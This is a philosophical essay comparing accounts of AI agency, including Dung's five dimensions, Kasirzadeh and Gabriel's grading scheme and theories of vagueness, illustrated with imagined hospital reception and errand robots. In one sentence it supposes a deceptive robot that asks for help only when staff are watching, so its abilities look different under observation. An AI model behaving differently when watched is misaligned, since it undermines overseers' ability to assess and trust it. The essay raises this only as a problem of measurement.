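Dung imagines a robot that selects its movements at random. He gives it no autonomy or efficacy, although in one sense it has both, since nobody prompts or steers it and it can knock over a chair. His reason is that its movements have no purpose, and real independence arguably involves pursuing one's own goals. Long-term plans and reasons for action also need goals, so a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to rank above zero on any of the other four dimensions. Those four are otherwise conceptually independent, so a system could in principle be high on any of them and low on the rest.

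This precondition means the account still has a threshold. Something is an agent if and only if it is minimally goal-directed, as judged by Dennett's test. The other dimensions only describe what kind of agent it is. Philosophers who think Dennett's test is too easy to pass will object here too, though Dung can reply that agency in this sense is undemanding, since bacteria have it.

None of the five dimensions requires conscious experience. Dung leaves consciousness out partly because it is hard to study. If agency depended on it, every dispute about which beings are conscious would become a dispute about which are agents. He also wants the concept of agency to explain differences between animals or AI systems that consciousness couldn't explain. He leaves open whether an unconscious being could reach the highest level on every dimension, or whether some forms of agency require experience.

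Leaving consciousness out is most controversial for intentionality, as he admits. If acting for reasons requires consciousness, we can't determine a robot's level of intentionality without knowing whether it is conscious. We could still describe its goals, autonomy, efficacy and planning.

### Profiles of the four robots

The table applies Dung's definitions to the reception desk. For the operated robot, it again covers only the machine in the lobby.

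| Dimension | Recorded robot | Operated robot (machine only) | Language-model robot | Errand robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None: a keyword rule predicts its behaviour better than a goal does | None: the goals belong to the employee | Minimal: we predict its replies best by assuming that it wants to help | Minimal, perhaps high: it keeps heading for the pharmacy despite obstacles and may weigh expected results |
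| Autonomy | None: it waits for a keyword | None: it waits for the employee to type | None: it waits for someone to speak | Minimal: it approaches visitors unprompted, but its main goal comes from the hospital |
| Efficacy | None: its sounds serve no goal of its own | None: its sounds serve the employee's goal | None: it gives information and the visitor does the rest | Low if staff supervise it, high if it gets around without help or monitoring |
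| Planning | None: it has learned nothing about what leads to what | None: any planning happens in the back room | Probably minimal: its training rewarded whole answers, so early words had value for what they led to | Minimal or more: it checks the opening hours before setting off |
| Intentionality | None: it has no beliefs | None: the beliefs belong to the employee | Uncertain: it uses information flexibly but may not reflect on its reasons | Uncertain: it runs on the same model |

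The recorded robot and the operated machine score zero on every dimension, as does the desk they sit on. The table gives separate reasons for these scores, but both machines would score zero anyway because neither has goals.

Learning raises a system's autonomy only if the system also starts its own behaviour. The language-model robot therefore has no autonomy, even though it learned almost everything it can do. A video-game guard that patrols a corridor by a fixed rule has more autonomy than a model trained on an enormous body of text. Dung assumes that each dimension is unified, but starting behaviour and learning seem to be different abilities, and we could reasonably give each its own dimension.

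The errand robot's standing instruction doesn't specify whom to approach or when, which supports the claim that the robot has minimal autonomy. A critic might object that the instruction is simply a prompt that never expires, but if switching a machine on counted as prompting it, no machine could be autonomous. The robot could even move towards high autonomy by using its memory. Suppose it learned that people often get lost near the east lift and began to go there when it had nothing else to do. It would then have acquired a goal, in the minimal sense, that nobody gave it.

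The robot's efficacy depends partly on how the hospital uses it. If a staff member started watching it through a camera and freeing it whenever it got stuck, its efficacy would fall from high to low, even though the robot itself hadn't changed. It also can't get a visitor to the pharmacy unless she follows it.

### When one system has more agency than another

People who say that one system has more agency than another may mean on a single dimension, which they should then name. Dung also gives a rule for the claim when no dimension is named. System A has more agency than system B if A is at least equal to B on every dimension and higher on at least one. Although "if" alone leaves open whether A could have more agency in some other way, Dung presents the rule as giving the claim's truth conditions, so it is natural to read it as "if and only if".

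System A has more agency than system B exactly when A's level is at least as high as B's on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it can leave two systems unranked even when they differ.

The rule ranks the errand robot above the language-model robot. The errand robot is higher on autonomy because it approaches people unprompted, and higher on efficacy because it drives through the building. It is at least equal on the other dimensions because it has everything the language-model robot has, including the same model. We don't need to know whether the model has beliefs to rank them, since the answer will be the same for both robots.

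A dog is harder to compare with the errand robot. The dog is highly autonomous by the standard that Dung applies to cats and other mammals, and the robot isn't, unless it has begun to develop its own goals. The dog's efficacy is also at least as high. But the robot may be better at planning. It can look up the opening hours, choose a lift and arrange to collect the visitor afterwards, whereas Dung credits mammals in general with only minimal planning. If the robot does plan further ahead, neither has more agency than the other. If it doesn't, the dog may have more, depending on which of them has goal-directed control or acts for reasons.

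We could rank the dog and the robot by turning the levels into numbers and adding them up. Suppose the dog scores 2 for autonomy and 1 for planning, the robot scores 1 and 2, and they are equal on everything else. They tie if both dimensions count equally, but the robot ranks higher if planning counts for slightly more, and the dog ranks higher if autonomy does. Dung gives no weights, and the definitions don't imply any.

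Unranked pairs could be common. If levels on the five dimensions varied independently and two systems never tied, one would rank above the other only if it were higher on all five. The chance of either system being higher on all five would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. Real systems are probably easier to rank because abilities tend to occur together and ties are frequent, as with the two robots that share a model.

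### Language models since 2023

Dung's remarks about language models fit the systems of 2023. He wrote that ChatGPT acts only after someone prompts it, and that language models without additions produce only text, so a person must carry out any other action. Such additions have since become common.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give a way to measure the change. They grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the ability to affect an environment. Goal complexity depends on how well a system can break a goal into subgoals and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They apply the scheme to four systems:

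| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension except generality. It can control a web browser, send commands to other programs and carry out long sequences of steps without direct supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that memory allows a system to pursue more complex goals by continuing a course of action over time, and that better reasoning can raise both autonomy and goal complexity. An agency profile can therefore change greatly while the underlying model stays the same, as it does between the language-model robot and the errand robot.

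Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. In Chai and Railton's cinema example, a more recent system buys the ticket itself. In Dung's terms, the purchase shows some efficacy, since no person has to carry it out. But the system may still have no autonomy, because it started only when someone asked for a ticket. Dung's minimal level of autonomy concerns who starts an activity, whereas systems have mainly changed in how much they do after one request. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version of autonomy captures this change better, since it measures how much of the work a system can do without direction.

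They also suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks a system completes, compared with what people need for similar tasks. Task length is useful to know, but it doesn't measure planning directly. A system might finish a long task by reacting to each result, while a chess engine may look many moves ahead to choose a single move. The errand robot could guide visitors for eight hours without planning beyond the current trip.

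### Other schemes and what they count

The language-model robot would also score higher on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme than on Dung's. They give text-only ChatGPT-3.5 level 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. It waits for prompts and can't act on the physical world, but it can solve problems within a conversation and influence what people think and decide. By the same reasoning, the language-model robot would get at least level 2 for both, while Dung would give it nothing for either.

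They rate a system's efficacy by combining the size of its effects with the kind of environment it works in. The environment can be simulated, "mediated" (the system affects the real world only through people) or physical. A system with limited effects gets level 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one. Assuming that both robots have limited effects, the language-model robot would be at level 2 and the errand robot at level 3. On Dung's account, only one of these robots has efficacy, but here they are one level apart.

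The difference reflects the schemes' different purposes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help regulators, so their efficacy levels also indicate risk, and bad advice can be dangerous even if a person has to act on it. They also treat deployment in services with hundreds of millions of users as a large increase in efficacy, so installing copies of the language-model robot in every hospital might raise its level without changing how any one copy works. They don't grade acting for reasons or require an agent to have mental states like ours.

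*Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) proposes a single scale instead of a profile, with minimal agency at the bottom and Davidson's intentional action at the top. One of the levels between them requires a "minimal theory of mind", an idea psychologists use to explain how young children and apes can keep track of what others believe without fully understanding belief. For example, if a visitor last came to the hospital before the pharmacy moved, a robot with this ability would register where she last encountered the pharmacy and expect her to go there.

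Longin thinks that all AI systems reach the bottom level, because even a system that follows fixed rules uses energy to affect its environment and has a function to carry out. The recorded robot would probably reach it too, although it gets zeros throughout Dung's profile. He thinks a system would reach the middle level only if its design let it track the goals of what it observes. Longin wrote before today's language models, so his examples don't settle where the language-model robot belongs. The errand robot's wheels would count only if they helped it keep track of people, and both robots could be on the same level.

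A further scheme comes from German sociology. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln*, asked whether we should reserve "action" for the intended behaviour of conscious humans. They proposed three levels, which Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, presents in English:

- *Causality*: having an effect, from a brief disturbance to a lasting change in what happens.
- *Contingency*: being able to act differently, from choosing among preset options to generating new actions.
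- *Intentionality*: acting in a way that people describe or control in terms of beliefs and intentions, from simple dispositions to complex meanings.

For Rammert, a cash machine and a bank clerk who both hand over money are equal at the level of causality. He also argues that people often act below their highest level, and suggests that only about five per cent of what they do involves reflected intentions. Because he grades particular activities, a human receptionist who gives the same directions for the fiftieth time that day might act at a lower level than a language-model robot that composes a new reply. Dung grades what a system can do, so the routine wouldn't lower the receptionist's profile on his account. She keeps her ability to reflect even when she isn't using it.

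The recorded robot belongs at the level of causality. Rammert rates a record player as only "semi-active" on his separate scale for technical objects, and he sees little point in discussing the agency of such devices. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) places language models that work with people on creative tasks at the level of contingency, because the models adapt to the exchange and suggest alternatives. The language-model robot would fit there too.

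Either robot with a language model could also reach the level of intentionality if engineers and visitors found it useful to explain or direct its behaviour in terms of what it "wants" and "intends". On Dung's account, the fact that people talk this way wouldn't show that the robot acts for reasons.

All these schemes mainly describe one system at a time, but the errand robot and the visitor go to the pharmacy together. Sabine Thürmel's framework covers both individual and joint agency. Its main dimensions are activity level, adaptivity, interaction and the personification of others, which roughly means treating them as persons. The errand robot would rate fairly high on the first three, but following a visitor's movements doesn't show that it treats her as a person.

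Thürmel's *Participation in Smart Systems* also discusses two ways partners can commit to a joint task. Each may stick to it because it serves their own goals, or they may have obligations to each other. Current technical agents may show the first kind of commitment, but not necessarily the second. If the errand robot left halfway to greet someone else, the visitor might feel let down. But if the robot was only pursuing its own goal, it would have changed its plans without breaking a commitment to her.

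Thürmel also draws on a distinction between freedom in how to carry out a task and freedom to negotiate the task itself. The errand robot has some freedom to choose a route, but it can't ask the hospital for a different job. Dung's autonomy levels don't separate these two kinds of freedom.

### Is the list of dimensions arbitrary?

Dung's choice of five dimensions is open to question, because other schemes divide agency differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, Chai and Railton use seven, and Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, identifies five levels of agency in the relations between people and technology.

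Which of two systems has more agency can depend on which dimensions are counted. Dung's rule, applied to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, ranks three of the six possible pairs. It places Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car above AlphaGo. It does not rank the car against Claude, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. If generality is not counted as part of agency, the car ranks above both language models, and the rule ranks five of the six pairs.

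Dung defends his list of dimensions as useful. Earlier research linked each dimension to agency, so he isn't giving an old name to a new concept. The dimensions can apply to evolved and manufactured beings, whatever they are made of, and they don't reduce agency to intelligence or sentience. Describing a being's profile across the dimensions also gives more information than a yes or no answer about whether it is an agent. He also claims that the account is precise enough for research.

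These are good reasons to prefer several dimensions to one, but they don't single out these five, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list has most of the same advantages. Dung allows that his project could aim either to describe what agency really is or to provide a useful concept. The objection is much more serious for the first aim, because two lists that differ over generality can't both be complete and correct. Under the second, a regulator and someone who studies animal minds can choose different lists without either being wrong.

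Some comparisons also hold when we use a different list of dimensions. The errand robot ranks above the language-model robot on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's properties as well as Dung's, since it has more efficacy, is at least as autonomous and runs on the same model. But if each of two systems is ahead on some dimension, adding another dimension cannot rank them. We would have to remove a dimension or assign weights to the dimensions.

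### Efficacy and locked-in syndrome

Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move except to communicate with their eyes, has diminished agency. They are still an agent and have high levels on the other four dimensions, but they lack efficacy. He doesn't think this is true of people with paraplegia, who have many ways to affect their surroundings directly.

It seems wrong to give a human being the same level of efficacy as the language-model robot just because both provide information and leave the rest to others. Suppose a woman with locked-in syndrome uses her eyes to tell her lawyer to sell her house. Her decision causes the sale, so it would be strange to say she had no effect on the world.

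Dung could reply that "diminished" means only that she is lower on one dimension. She has lost the ability to do many things for herself, and an account of agency that ignored this would leave out something important to her. His rule also doesn't rank her below the errand robot. The robot has more efficacy, but she can act for reasons, has goals of her own and can plan years ahead. The rule ranks her below only those who can move and who at least match her on every other dimension.

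This reply addresses the worry that the account treats her as less than a robot, but it doesn't explain why effects that depend on other people should not count. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system that works only through people can reach level 4, above a robot with limited physical effects. Chai and Railton's seven capacities don't include efficacy, so losing the ability to move would not by itself lower someone's profile.

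Suppose a computer tracks the woman's eyes and lets her steer a wheelchair and open doors. She would regain much of her efficacy without gaining a new mental ability. This seems right if agency is the capacity to act, because she can now do more. Efficacy would then belong to a person together with her equipment, just as the errand robot owes much of its efficacy to its wheels.

But circumstances can also limit what someone can do. A visitor stuck in a hospital lift for an hour can do almost nothing elsewhere in the building, but few people would say she is less of an agent until the doors open. To avoid implying that she is, Dung would have to distinguish losing an ability from lacking the opportunity to use it, which his definition of efficacy does not do.

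## What kind of unclarity is left when a robot is a borderline case?

Two people could agree on every level in the errand robot's profile and still not know whether to call it an agent. Whether a robot is an agent can be unclear for at least five reasons. We may lack facts about the robot, or we may be using "agent" in several senses. The robot may have some ability only to a middling degree. It may have a lot of one ability and little of another, with no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Or the answer may depend on how we choose to describe the robot. Studying the robot more closely would help with only some of these problems.

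### Missing facts about the machine

A visitor who suspects that someone is typing the robot's words can find out by looking in the back room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness holds that the great majority of borderline cases can likewise be settled, though not by the means we have at hand. The entry contrasts these with *absolute* borderline cases, which nobody can settle. For example, if someone cut off one head of a two-headed man, we could know everything about the injury and still not know whether he had been decapitated.

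Many doubts about the errand robot concern ordinary facts, and Dung suggests ways to investigate each of his five dimensions. AlphaGo simulates possible continuations of a game before it moves, which is enough to show that it can plan to some extent. If a chatbot can't carry over what it learns from one conversation to the next, its ability to plan far ahead must be very limited. To find out whether a system can reflect on its reasons, researchers could adapt the tests they use on animals, or track the system's internal representations.

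Dung thinks that autonomy and efficacy usually show in a system's behaviour, but he makes an exception for systems that deceive people. If the errand robot asked for help with the lift buttons only when staff were watching, it would have more efficacy than it appeared to, and the staff would need to check its records to find out.

### Several senses of "agent"

An engineer and a philosopher who disagree about whether the recorded robot is an agent may only be using the word "agent" differently, as with the two readings of "minimal agency". If so, they can clear up the confusion by saying what they mean by it.

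Choosing one sense of a word doesn't guarantee a clear answer, though. Even when "bank" means the side of a river, there is no exact point where the bank stops and the field begins. Each sense of "agent" can likewise have an unclear boundary.

### Matters of degree

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, there is no absolute answer to whether a 180 cm man counts as tall. People give conflicting answers, and measuring him to the nearest millimetre wouldn't help, since nobody doubts his height.

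Robots can be borderline in the same way. Goal-directedness involves reaching a goal despite disturbances, so imagine an errand robot that can get past 10,000 kinds of obstacle on its way to the pharmacy. An engineer builds a second robot that can handle 9,999 kinds, a third that can handle 9,998, and so on. The last robot in the series follows a painted line and stops for good at the first obstacle. We can then argue as follows:

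1. The robot that can handle 10,000 kinds of obstacle is goal-directed.
2. If a robot that can handle some number of kinds is goal-directed, so is a robot that can handle one kind fewer.
3. So the robot that can't handle any obstacle is goal-directed.

Each premise seems true, but the conclusion seems false. This is a *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. In the traditional version, given in Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018), a million grains make a heap and the word "heap" has no sharp boundary, so it seems to follow that a single grain is a heap.

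We can remove this kind of unclarity by stipulating a boundary. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 m. A hospital could likewise agree to call a robot goal-directed if it can handle at least 5,000 of the 10,000 obstacles. The rule might be useful for comparing products, but the hospital would have chosen the boundary rather than discovered it.

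### Dimensions with no exchange rate

Even after we set a boundary on each dimension, we still need to decide how to combine the dimensions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a word can also be vague about which features count towards whether it applies, and how much each one counts. When we call behaviour "intelligent", for instance, we leave open which qualities matter and how to add them up. Arthur Burks called this "combination vagueness" in 1946, and William Alston wrote of "multidimensional vagueness" in 1964.

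The errand robot is good at pursuing its goal and probably poor at reflecting on its reasons. Someone who thinks agency is mostly about pursuing goals will be inclined to call the robot an agent, and someone who thinks agency is mostly about reasons won't, even if they agree on exactly how good the robot is at both.

A simple formula makes the problem more precise. Give a system a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions, and call these scores x₁ to x₅. Give each dimension a weight, w₁ to w₅, according to its importance. The system counts as an agent if the weighted average of its scores reaches a threshold t:

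(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅) ≥ t

Dung doesn't propose such a sum, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the errand robot scores 0.8 for goal-directedness, 0.5 for autonomy, 0.6 for efficacy, 0.4 for planning and 0.1 for intentionality, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Weights | Calculation | Weighted average | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions equal | 2.4 ÷ 5 | 0.48 | No |
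| Intentionality left out | 2.3 ÷ 4 | 0.575 | Yes |
| Intentionality counted twice | 2.5 ÷ 6 | about 0.42 | No |

The same robot gets a different verdict. The verdict would also change if we kept the weights equal and lowered the threshold to 0.45, but that change would be due to vagueness of degree.

If several choices of weights and threshold are acceptable, a system is *determinately* an agent if it reaches the threshold on every acceptable choice, determinately not an agent if it reaches the threshold on none, and borderline otherwise. This definition borrows from *supervaluationism*, a theory of vagueness on which a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. If all the choices above are acceptable, the errand robot is borderline.

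Some cases are still clear under the formula. The recorded robot scores 0 on every dimension, so its average is 0 whatever the weights, and it fails any threshold above 0. An adult human might score at least 0.8 on every dimension. Her average would then be at least 0.8 whatever the weights, so she would pass any threshold up to 0.8.

Dung's rule ranks one system above another when it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. That system then has the higher weighted average for every choice of positive weights. If each system is ahead on some dimension, we can reverse their order by changing the weights, as with the dog and the errand robot. The rule therefore ranks one system above another exactly when the first has the higher average whatever positive weights we choose.

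### Which weights are acceptable?

Clear cases can rule out some weights. Suppose a woman with locked-in syndrome scores 0 for efficacy and 0.9 on each of the other four dimensions. With equal weights her average is 0.72, but she would fall below the threshold of 0.5 if efficacy counted more than 3.2 times as much as each other dimension. She is plainly an agent, so we should reject weights that put her below the threshold.

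The errand robot's status, however, depends on how much weight intentionality gets. If the other four dimensions have equal weight, the robot reaches the threshold only if intentionality counts for no more than three quarters as much as each of them. The robot would determinately fail if all acceptable weights for intentionality were above that figure, and determinately pass if none were. It is borderline only if acceptable weights fall on both sides, and it may be unclear which weights are acceptable.

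People can also disagree about the formula. An average lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. If we instead multiply the errand robot's five scores and take the fifth root, which gives low scores more influence, we get about 0.39. Someone who thinks agency requires acting for reasons would reject both methods and require a minimum score for intentionality. We could remove all of this unclarity by adopting one formula with one set of weights, but we would need a reason to prefer it, and the facts about the robot don't provide one.

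### Could there be a boundary that nobody knows?

*Epistemicists* think that vague words have sharp boundaries. According to *Vagueness*, a chapter for a Routledge companion to the philosophy of language, they take vagueness to be mainly our ignorance of where these boundaries are. On this view, "agent" has one correct choice of weights and threshold, so the errand robot either is or isn't an agent, but we don't know which.

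This may sound absurd, but there is a short argument for it. In the series of 10,000 robots, the first premise is true and the conclusion is false, so by ordinary logic the second premise must be false. So some goal-directed robot in the series has a neighbour, with one obstacle fewer, that isn't goal-directed. People who deny this have to change something else, and Mahtani notes that many theories of vagueness require a radical rethink of classical accounts of logic and language. Supervaluationists, for example, accept that there is a last goal-directed robot in the series but deny that this is true of any particular robot.

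Nothing obvious would make 0.75 the correct relative weight for intentionality rather than 0.74. An epistemicist can reply that people's use of the word "agent" fixes the weight in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. That is easier to accept for "heap", where people agree that the number and arrangement of grains matter, than for "agent", where they disagree about which dimensions to include. But this objection to epistemicism doesn't show where the argument from logic goes wrong.

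The disagreement makes little difference to a hospital with a robot at its reception desk, because it can't find the boundary of agency by experiment, whether that boundary is unknowable or doesn't exist. Epistemicists call the problem ignorance, but they don't expect a test of the robot to remove it. This differs from not knowing whether an employee is hidden in the back room, which the hospital could settle by looking.

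### Cases the concept wasn't made for

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann suggested another reason why it can be unclear whether a word applies. As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a word has *open texture* if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined looking into the next room and seeing a cat that later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. It is unclear whether we should say that it was a cat with extraordinary properties or that it belonged to a new species, because nobody has needed a rule for such cases.

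Shapiro and Roberts connect some examples of open texture with assumptions we make when we use a word. One example, which they take from Simon Blackburn, is "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. When technology separated the two roles, it was pointless to ask which woman was the "real" mother, because the word had never had to distinguish those roles.

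Robots may have had a similar effect on the word "agent". Until recently, anything that could answer an unexpected question in a full sentence could also start a conversation, want things and give reasons for what it did. Because people had all these abilities, nobody had to decide how much each one mattered. The language-model robot can answer such a question but can't start a conversation, and it may lack the other abilities too. This would explain why there is no agreed way to weigh the dimensions against each other.

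Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because we can't foresee every kind of case. Suppose the hospital adopted exact weights and an exact threshold today, and next year installed forty errand robots that share one model and one memory. The formula couldn't settle whether they were one agent or forty, because we would need to know what we were scoring before we could apply it. Shapiro and Roberts note that when such cases arise, people can decide them one way or the other, let the word acquire several uses, or coin new words.

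Waismann's discussion doesn't always separate this problem from a lack of evidence. In the cat example, he asks both whether we can ever be certain that there is a cat next door and what we should call the giant creature. Hanoch Ben-Yami criticises him for failing to distinguish points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction matters for robots. Finding a hidden employee at the controls would show that we were wrong about the facts. But we may learn that forty robots share a memory, have made no mistake, and still not know how many agents there are.

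Some philosophers would object that science can settle such questions. On a popular view, words like "gold" mark real divisions in nature, so scientists can discover whether a strange new metal is gold even if our present definition leaves the question open. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but point out that which divisions matter can depend on our purpose. We class tomatoes with lettuce when we write recipes and with oranges when we do biology. If "agent" worked like "gold", scientists might discover where its boundary lies. So far, biologists who study bacteria and regulators who study software have had reasons to draw it in different places.

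### Does Dung's account give determinate answers?

Dung thinks an account of agency should be determinate. By this he means that, for most kinds of beings, there should be a fact about whether they are agents, and researchers should in principle be able to look for evidence of it. He accepts that there are probably borderline cases, but a concept that left most beings in doubt would be much less useful.

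His account handles the problem of weights well, because minimal goal-directedness alone settles whether something is an agent. The errand robot is an agent even if it reflects little on its reasons, and so is the language-model robot, even though it has no autonomy or efficacy. The weighted formula could give a different result. If the language-model robot scored 0.4 for goal-directedness, 0.2 for planning, 0.1 for intentionality and 0 for the rest, its weighted average would be at most 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5, whatever the weights.

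Comparisons are also more determinate on Dung's account than on the formula. When the dog and the errand robot are each ahead on some dimension, "The dog has more agency than the errand robot" is false under Dung's rule, but on the formula it is true for some weights and false for others.

But a single dimension can still be vague. Minimal goal-directedness depends on whether ascribing goals to a system helps us predict its behaviour, and this help comes in degrees. The first of the 10,000 robots has too many responses to obstacles for us to list, so it is much easier to predict its behaviour by assuming that it is trying to reach the pharmacy. With a robot that can handle only three kinds of obstacle, we may as well learn the three responses. Somewhere in between, ascribing a goal helps a little, and Dung doesn't say how much it has to help for the robot to count as minimally goal-directed.

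How much assuming a goal helps may also depend on who is predicting the robot's movements. A visitor knows nothing about the software, so assuming a goal helps her a great deal. An engineer with the complete code and a fast computer could predict the same movements without mentioning the pharmacy. Dung replies that the patterns in the behaviour are objective. The robot keeps ending up at the pharmacy from many starting points, whether or not the engineer needs to notice this.

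The reply answers the worry about observers, but it doesn't remove the vagueness. A hill's height is objective, yet it may be unclear whether the hill is a mountain. In the same way, each robot in the series has an objective pattern of behaviour, and the pattern gradually weakens from one robot to the next. We still have to decide how strong the pattern must be for a robot to count as an agent.

Dung could accept this, because he claims only that most kinds of beings are clear cases. That seems right for living things, all of which he counts as goal-directed. The claim may be less certain for machines, because engineers could build every robot in the series if they had a reason to, and most of the machines they do build might not be clear cases.

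### Agency at a level of abstraction

The engineer and the visitor differ in which features of the robot they take into account. The philosophers Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, made this difference part of their account of agency. They call the set of features that someone uses to describe a system a *level of abstraction*. At a given level, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

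- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

They illustrate the idea with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for possible moves. An operator picks a bead at random to choose the machine's move. After a win or a draw, the operator adds beads for the moves the machine made, and after a loss the operator takes beads away, so the machine gradually stops losing.

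A spectator at a single game sees Menace make and respond to moves, but has no evidence that it learns. At this level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, so it isn't an agent. Over a whole tournament its way of playing changes, which makes it adaptable and therefore an agent. Someone who can also see the boxes and the instructions will find that the number of beads changed, which is a change of state, but the rule stayed the same. At this level, Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

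The same can happen with the errand robot if it has learned to wait near the east lift. A visitor who meets it once can't see that it learns. A receptionist who watches it for a month sees its habits change. An engineer might find that the language model hasn't changed since the hospital installed it. The robot has added notes to its memory, which give the model more text to work from. The robot is adaptable at the receptionist's level but not at the engineer's.

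*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, puts more emphasis on the designer's point of view and uses their levels of abstraction to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents. The engineer can see more, but we shouldn't assume that the most detailed description is always the right one. If we could describe a person's brain in enough detail, her learning might also turn out to be a change of state under fixed laws. We wouldn't conclude that she had never learned anything or that she wasn't an agent.

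For software whose code users can't inspect, Floridi and Sanders prefer a level of abstraction that leaves the code out. Oddly, this suggests that the errand robot could stop counting as an agent if the company behind it published the code, even though the robot would work as before. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the robot was always an agent at the level that leaves the code out and not at the level that includes it, and that publication would change only which level is appropriate for its users. This reply is consistent, but it means that the question "Is the robot an agent?" is incomplete until we specify a level.

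### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), mostly reinforcement learning researchers at Google DeepMind, reach a broader conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They divide a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' minimal agency into four conditions and argue that we can't apply any of them without making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together, the four choices make up a *reference frame*.

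An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings, but there is often more than one plausible place to draw it. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or part of the world. The same problem arose with the operated robot, which contains an agent only if we extend the boundary to include the back room.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wing flaps, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. In less obvious cases, we need a causal model to apply this condition, and the answer can change with which variables the model includes. For example, the errand robot's decision to approach a visitor seems to start with the robot if our model leaves out the standing instruction. If we include the instruction, the decision may seem to start with the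 hospital.

The condition that an agent has goals is too easy to meet unless we restrict it. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill. Abel and colleagues support this point with a result about inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome, because then no action is better than any other. Researchers therefore add principles that don't come from the behaviour, such as a preference for simpler explanations.

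Finally, an agent must adapt what it does to what happens to it. If a robot turns left whenever a trolley is on its right, we could say that it adapts, because its output changes with its input, or that it doesn't, because it follows the same rule throughout. Abel and colleagues conclude that we have to choose which changes count before we can say whether a system adapts.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but the examples support only the weaker claim that there is a choice. Saying that the errand robot is trying to reach the pharmacy helps us predict what it will do, whereas saying that a rock wants to convince us that it is a rock doesn't help us predict anything, and that is a reason to prefer one frame to another. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a principle for choosing frames, but they leave open which principles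 we can defend. Their argument is also informal, since they haven't yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim.

The point about boundaries may also be less troubling than it looks. If we add the back room to the operated robot and reach a new verdict, that verdict is about a different thing. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three conditions also depend on a frame, so their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

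### Is dependence on a description a kind of indeterminacy?

The reception robot says that the pharmacy is on the left. It is on the left for someone coming out of the lift and on the right for someone coming the other way. This doesn't make the pharmacy's location indeterminate, because "left" depends on which way a person is facing. Once we specify a direction, the answer is definite.

If agency depends on a level or a frame, it could be definite in the same way. The errand robot can plainly adapt when judged by a month of its behaviour and plainly not adapt when judged by its code. The receptionist and the engineer may both be right, and neither has found a borderline case. They also aren't using "agent" in different senses, since they could apply the same three conditions to different descriptions of the robot.

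Some unclarity can remain after we have chosen a description. The receptionist may notice a slight change in where the robot waits and wonder whether the change is large enough to count as adapting. This is vagueness of degree, and she would need a more precise standard to remove it.

A bigger problem arises when someone asks whether the robot is an agent without specifying a description. We could treat frames as we treated weights, and call something determinately an agent if it is one on every acceptable frame. If we accepted every frame that Abel and colleagues allow, hardly anything would be a clear case, because we could give even a rock a goal. So we need grounds for rejecting frames. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) distinguish levels of abstraction from conceptual schemes and argue that their method doesn't lead to relativism, because we can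 compare levels by how well they explain the evidence and serve the purpose of the description.

A purpose can be enough to settle the choice. A safety inspector who approves the errand robot in March needs to know whether it might behave differently in June. A one-minute demonstration wouldn't show her this, and knowing that the model is unchanged wouldn't reassure her if new notes in its memory can send the robot somewhere else. She should judge it by months of behaviour, and by that standard it adapts. Someone who has no purpose in mind and only wants to know whether the robot is *really* an agent may have no such reason to prefer the receptionist's description to the engineer's.

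## Should "agency" be narrowed, kept flexible or tied to social practice?

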